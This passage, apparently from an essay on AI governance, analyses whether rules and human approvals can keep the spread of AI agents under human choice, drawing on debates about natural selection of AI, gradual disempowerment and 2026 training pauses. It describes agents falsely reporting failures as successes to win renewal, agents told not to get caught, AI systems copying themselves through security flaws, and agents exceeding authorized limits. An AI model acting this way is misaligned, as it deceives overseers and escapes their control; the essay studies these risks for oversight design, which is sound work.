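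Past requests don't show everything a change would allow. If agents know about the limit of 16, they may never have asked for 64, so the summary could be empty even if they would start asking after the change. A formal comparison can find requests that nobody has made, but it can't show which of them are likely, so reviewers benefit from having both. Ordinary software should produce them, because a model that got the rule wrong could repeat the mistake in the summary. A trial run can also expose faults in the software that applies the rules. If Google had tried the policy with blank fields on an isolated copy of Service Control, the copy would presumably have crashed before customers were affected.

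These safeguards are secondary rules too, so they also need protection. A requirement for two approvals gives little protection if one administrator can reduce it to one. For a similar reason, many countries make their constitutions harder to amend than ordinary laws. An organization can require at least as many approvals to change the process for amending rules as to loosen any rule. It can also split the credentials for its management account so that nobody can use them alone.

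## Whether rules or approvals can keep the spread of AI agents under human choice

An organization can protect the process for amending its rules well and still end up running a mix of agents that nobody chose. The mix shifts a little each time a rule renews one agent and lets another lapse, or a team copies a setup that worked for another team. Some researchers expect these shifts to add up to a kind of evolution that people don't direct.

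### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some kinds multiply faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or living things. AI systems come in many versions, developers carry features over from one version to the next, and customers keep some versions and drop others, so Hendrycks expects selection to shape AI systems too.

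He also argues that selection tends to produce *selfish* systems, whose behavior helps them spread at people's expense, even if they don't intend it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, calls AI systems selfish if they help people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

In a story that Hendrycks calls speculative, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell them not to get caught. The agents told not to get caught have more options and generally do better, so other companies copy this approach. Companies also gradually reduce oversight. They check an agent's work carefully at first, stop after months without a correction, and later give the agent open-ended goals, bank accounts and control over other agents. Companies that hold back lose out to less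 cautious competitors.

### The reply that people control the breeding

The most developed reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or not letting them reproduce. The outcome, they say, depends on who controls reproduction, and they call a population *domesticated* if people do. By that measure, today's AI systems are domesticated. People decided what to develop and release, so GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. They argue that Hendrycks's conditions cover both breeding and blind selection, but that his prediction of selfishness follows only from blind selection.

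They don't think commercial competition changes this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish unsafe airlines. They concede that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. They also concede that the danger Hendrycks describes could be real if AI systems *went feral*, meaning that they began to copy themselves without supervision.

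Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a similar distinction in a 2026 paper. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. But they object that the domestication reply assumes a central authority. Anyone can copy and modify an openly released AI model, and many users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders. He argues that breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere.

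The three scientists also object that people bred animals for traits like fur color, which don't affect control, but will select AI systems for intelligence, which does. Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak for agents that can start machines and change configurations, because a chess program can't affect who controls it.

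Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that even human breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting security flaws. Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that the systems may be opaque, but notes that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. He supports the scientists' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

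The breeding analogy is a good answer to the prediction that AI agents will become selfish, but a weaker answer to whether humans will choose which agents spread. Darwin distinguished *methodical* selection, in which a breeder aims at a result, from *unconscious* selection, in which people favor certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich discuss both. If an organization's agents change through unconscious selection, people are involved at every step, but nobody has decided which agents the organization will end up running.

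### A thousand slots and two versions

Suppose the organization has slots for 1,000 agents and starts with 500 copies each of versions A and B. In each round it renews 95% of A's copies and 90% of B's, then refills the free slots in proportion to the survivors. In the first round, 475 copies of A and 450 of B survive. Version A gets slightly more than half of the 75 free slots and ends the round with about 514 copies. Refilling keeps the survivors' proportions, so the ratio between the versions after n rounds is

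Aₙ / Bₙ = (A₀ / B₀) × (0.95 / 0.90)ⁿ

| Round | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 514 | 486 |
| 10 | 632 | 368 |
| 50 | 937 | 63 |

Nobody decided that version A should have 94% of the slots. A large head start for version B wouldn't have stopped A from spreading. If A had started with only ten copies, it would still have had half the slots after 85 rounds, or less than four days if a round lasts an hour.

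Whether this matters depends on why A is renewed more often. If it does better work, the organization would probably welcome the change. But suppose both versions complete 90% of their tasks, and a rule renews every agent that reports success. B reports its failures honestly, while A reports half of its failures as successes. The rule then renews 95% of A's copies and 90% of B's, so A takes over even though it completes no more of its tasks than B.

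If a rule admits any agent that meets a performance target, the target determines which agents spread. The 2026 simulation study *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* describes the same process for whole models, with benchmark scores acting as selection pressure because high-scoring models attract more use and so leave more descendants. Like Boudry, Eric Drexler doubts that such selection creates survival drives. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay on AI Prospects, he worries instead about systems that succeed on measures people chose and still do harm, as social media algorithms did when companies optimized them for engagement.

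Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system might hide its selfish motives from the people selecting it. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that designers would have to miss its gradual build-up over many generations. No such motive is needed in the example, since any tendency to report failures as successes would spread under this rule. But their second point still applies, because someone who noticed the false reports could stop them.

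A quota of 1,000 limits the total but not each version's share, so every slot that A gains comes from B. A separate quota for each version would keep the shares constant, but someone would have to decide what they should be.

Human approval changes the outcome only if the approver's decisions depend on the version. If she refuses one renewal in ten at random, A's share grows exactly as before. If she divides the free slots equally between the versions, A levels off at two-thirds. Careless approval could even give one version an advantage. If approvers renewed 97% of the copies of a version that explains itself well and 92% of one that doesn't, the first would have about 93% of the slots after fifty rounds, even if both did equally good work.

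Checking the agents' reports helps most when the organization responds to false ones by acting against the whole version. If it checks one in ten reported successes, it has about a 93% chance of catching at least one of A's false reports in the first round. Removing only the copies it catches lowers A's renewal rate from 95% to 94.5%, and A still takes over, but withdrawing the whole version stops A from spreading. Boudry says AI companies already respond to apparent deception in this way, by retraining their models.

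A's success also concentrates risk. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that related AI systems share weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) and infrastructure, so one fault can affect them all. In its model, selection favors the type with the highest expected *logarithm* of growth, which gives great weight to rare disasters. Suppose a fault sometimes destroys 90% of A's copies. In log growth, A gains ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.054 on B each round and loses ln(10) ≈ 2.3 when the fault strikes. B therefore wins in the long run if the fault strikes more often than about once in 43 rounds. Until a fault strikes, A keeps spreading, and a manager who looks only at renewal rates sees no reason to stop it.

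There is little evidence on whether real agents behave like this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) deliberately creates the conditions for selection in an artificial market where language models answer arithmetic problems. It presents the experiment as one data point in a debate that theory hasn't settled.

### Approving launches among 30,000 agents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. If that total stays steady, the number of launches per day equals the number of agents running divided by the average run length in days. The table assumes two minutes of review per launch and six hours of reviewing per person per day.

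| Average run | Launches per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720,000 | 4,000 |
| 8 hours | 90,000 | 500 |
| 1 day | 30,000 | 167 |
| 1 week | About 4,300 | 24 |

These figures leave out weekends and approval fatigue. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

An engineer could approve all forty agents for her project in one decision. She would know what they were for, but she would be approving her own request and wouldn't see what other teams were running. A person could instead approve each version before anyone runs it and set a maximum number of copies. Selection changes the mix of versions, so this would give people influence over which ones spread, though they wouldn't approve each copy.

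In the example, an ask rule could require approval before any version takes more than 60% of the slots. Version A would reach that point in the eighth round, when the approver would have several rounds of results to examine. The approver would answer one request instead of about 580 requests to fill free slots over the same period.

This requires the organization to define a version, which may be difficult because two agents built on the same model can have different instructions, tools and stored notes, and employees may change these every day. Employees may also copy one another without knowing much about what they are copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users whose AI assistants run under minimal supervision, because approving every decision would be impractical or expensive. Less successful users imitate more successful ones. They can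 learn which model and general attitude a peer chose and how satisfied the peer is, but not what strategy the peer's assistant follows. People make every choice in this model, but they choose by results without seeing how the assistants achieved them.

When agents can start copies of themselves within a quota, people set the limit, but the agent decides when to make a copy and perhaps which version to use. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want centralized human control over AI "reproduction" to be absolute and complete. Taken literally, that would rule out such an agent. Boudry and Friederich also want people to stay in control of copying, but they describe this as keeping it in line with overarching principles of planning, which a carefully chosen quota might satisfy.

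*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that the line between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to govern until regulators can measure it. One possible measure inside a company is the share of launches that agents start without a person's approval.

### The power to stop

Decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that people there could still stop large parts of the work. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that also covered running its most capable models with tools. The pauses came after agents had exceeded their authorized limits.

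The pauses count against the strongest reading of Hendrycks's argument, that competition leaves companies no choice, because both companies had rivals and stopped anyway. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and a company can accept that more easily than a year's delay.

Managers who halt a whole class of work also haven't made the everyday allocation decisions, such as which agents should get the next thousand slots. If the organization in the example stopped all its agents for two weeks and then restarted them under the same renewal rule, A's share would resume growing from where it had stopped. The power to stop agents satisfies one part of the five-part test, but a person who doesn't know that A is spreading, or why, fails the first two.

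### Many reasonable delegations

Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system seizes it. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and voting and consumer choice have less effect. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it, because the AI system is cheaper or faster. Losses in one area also weaken people's position in others, since economic power affects politics and culture. Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

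Handing computing decisions to rules fits this pattern in some ways. An organization replaces approvals with a rule because nobody has time to read the requests. It raises the agents' quota because they do useful work, and lets a model draft exceptions to the rule because the reviewers are behind. Each step is sensible, but eventually no employee may know why a particular agent is running. The former approvers also lose touch with what ordinary requests look like, so they would find it hard to resume reviewing them.

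Keeping the approvals might not prevent this, however. Suppose one organization caps its agents at 30,000 and lets rules handle the launches, while another records 90,000 approvals a day that nobody reads. The second has delegated just as much as the first, but its records make it look as if people chose every launch. The cap is one decision that people understand and can reverse, and it works without anyone's attention, so the first organization keeps more human control.

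But the organization has to be able to lower the cap in practice. An administrator needs a way to stop agents that are already running, and the organization has to be able to manage without them. If half the agents run payroll, answer customers and repair the other half, managers may be unwilling to cut the cap to 15,000, even though the software allows it. Kulveit and his co-authors would expect this sort of dependence. An organization could test for it by lowering the cap by a tenth for one day each quarter and seeing which work stops.

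Even a cap that people can freely lower controls only how many agents run. To control which agents run, people also have to decide which versions to allow and set the conditions for renewal. Those decisions could be few enough for people to make carefully if the organization limits the number of versions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit's, which it says all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The 2026 pauses give some reason to question that assumption, because people did interrupt the work. But individual companies decided on those pauses, while Kulveit's argument concerns whole societies. A company that keeps a strict cap may lose business to a competitor without one. Even if every company keeps to its own limit, ten companies with caps of 30,000 agents each can run 300,000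 in total without anyone having decided on that number.
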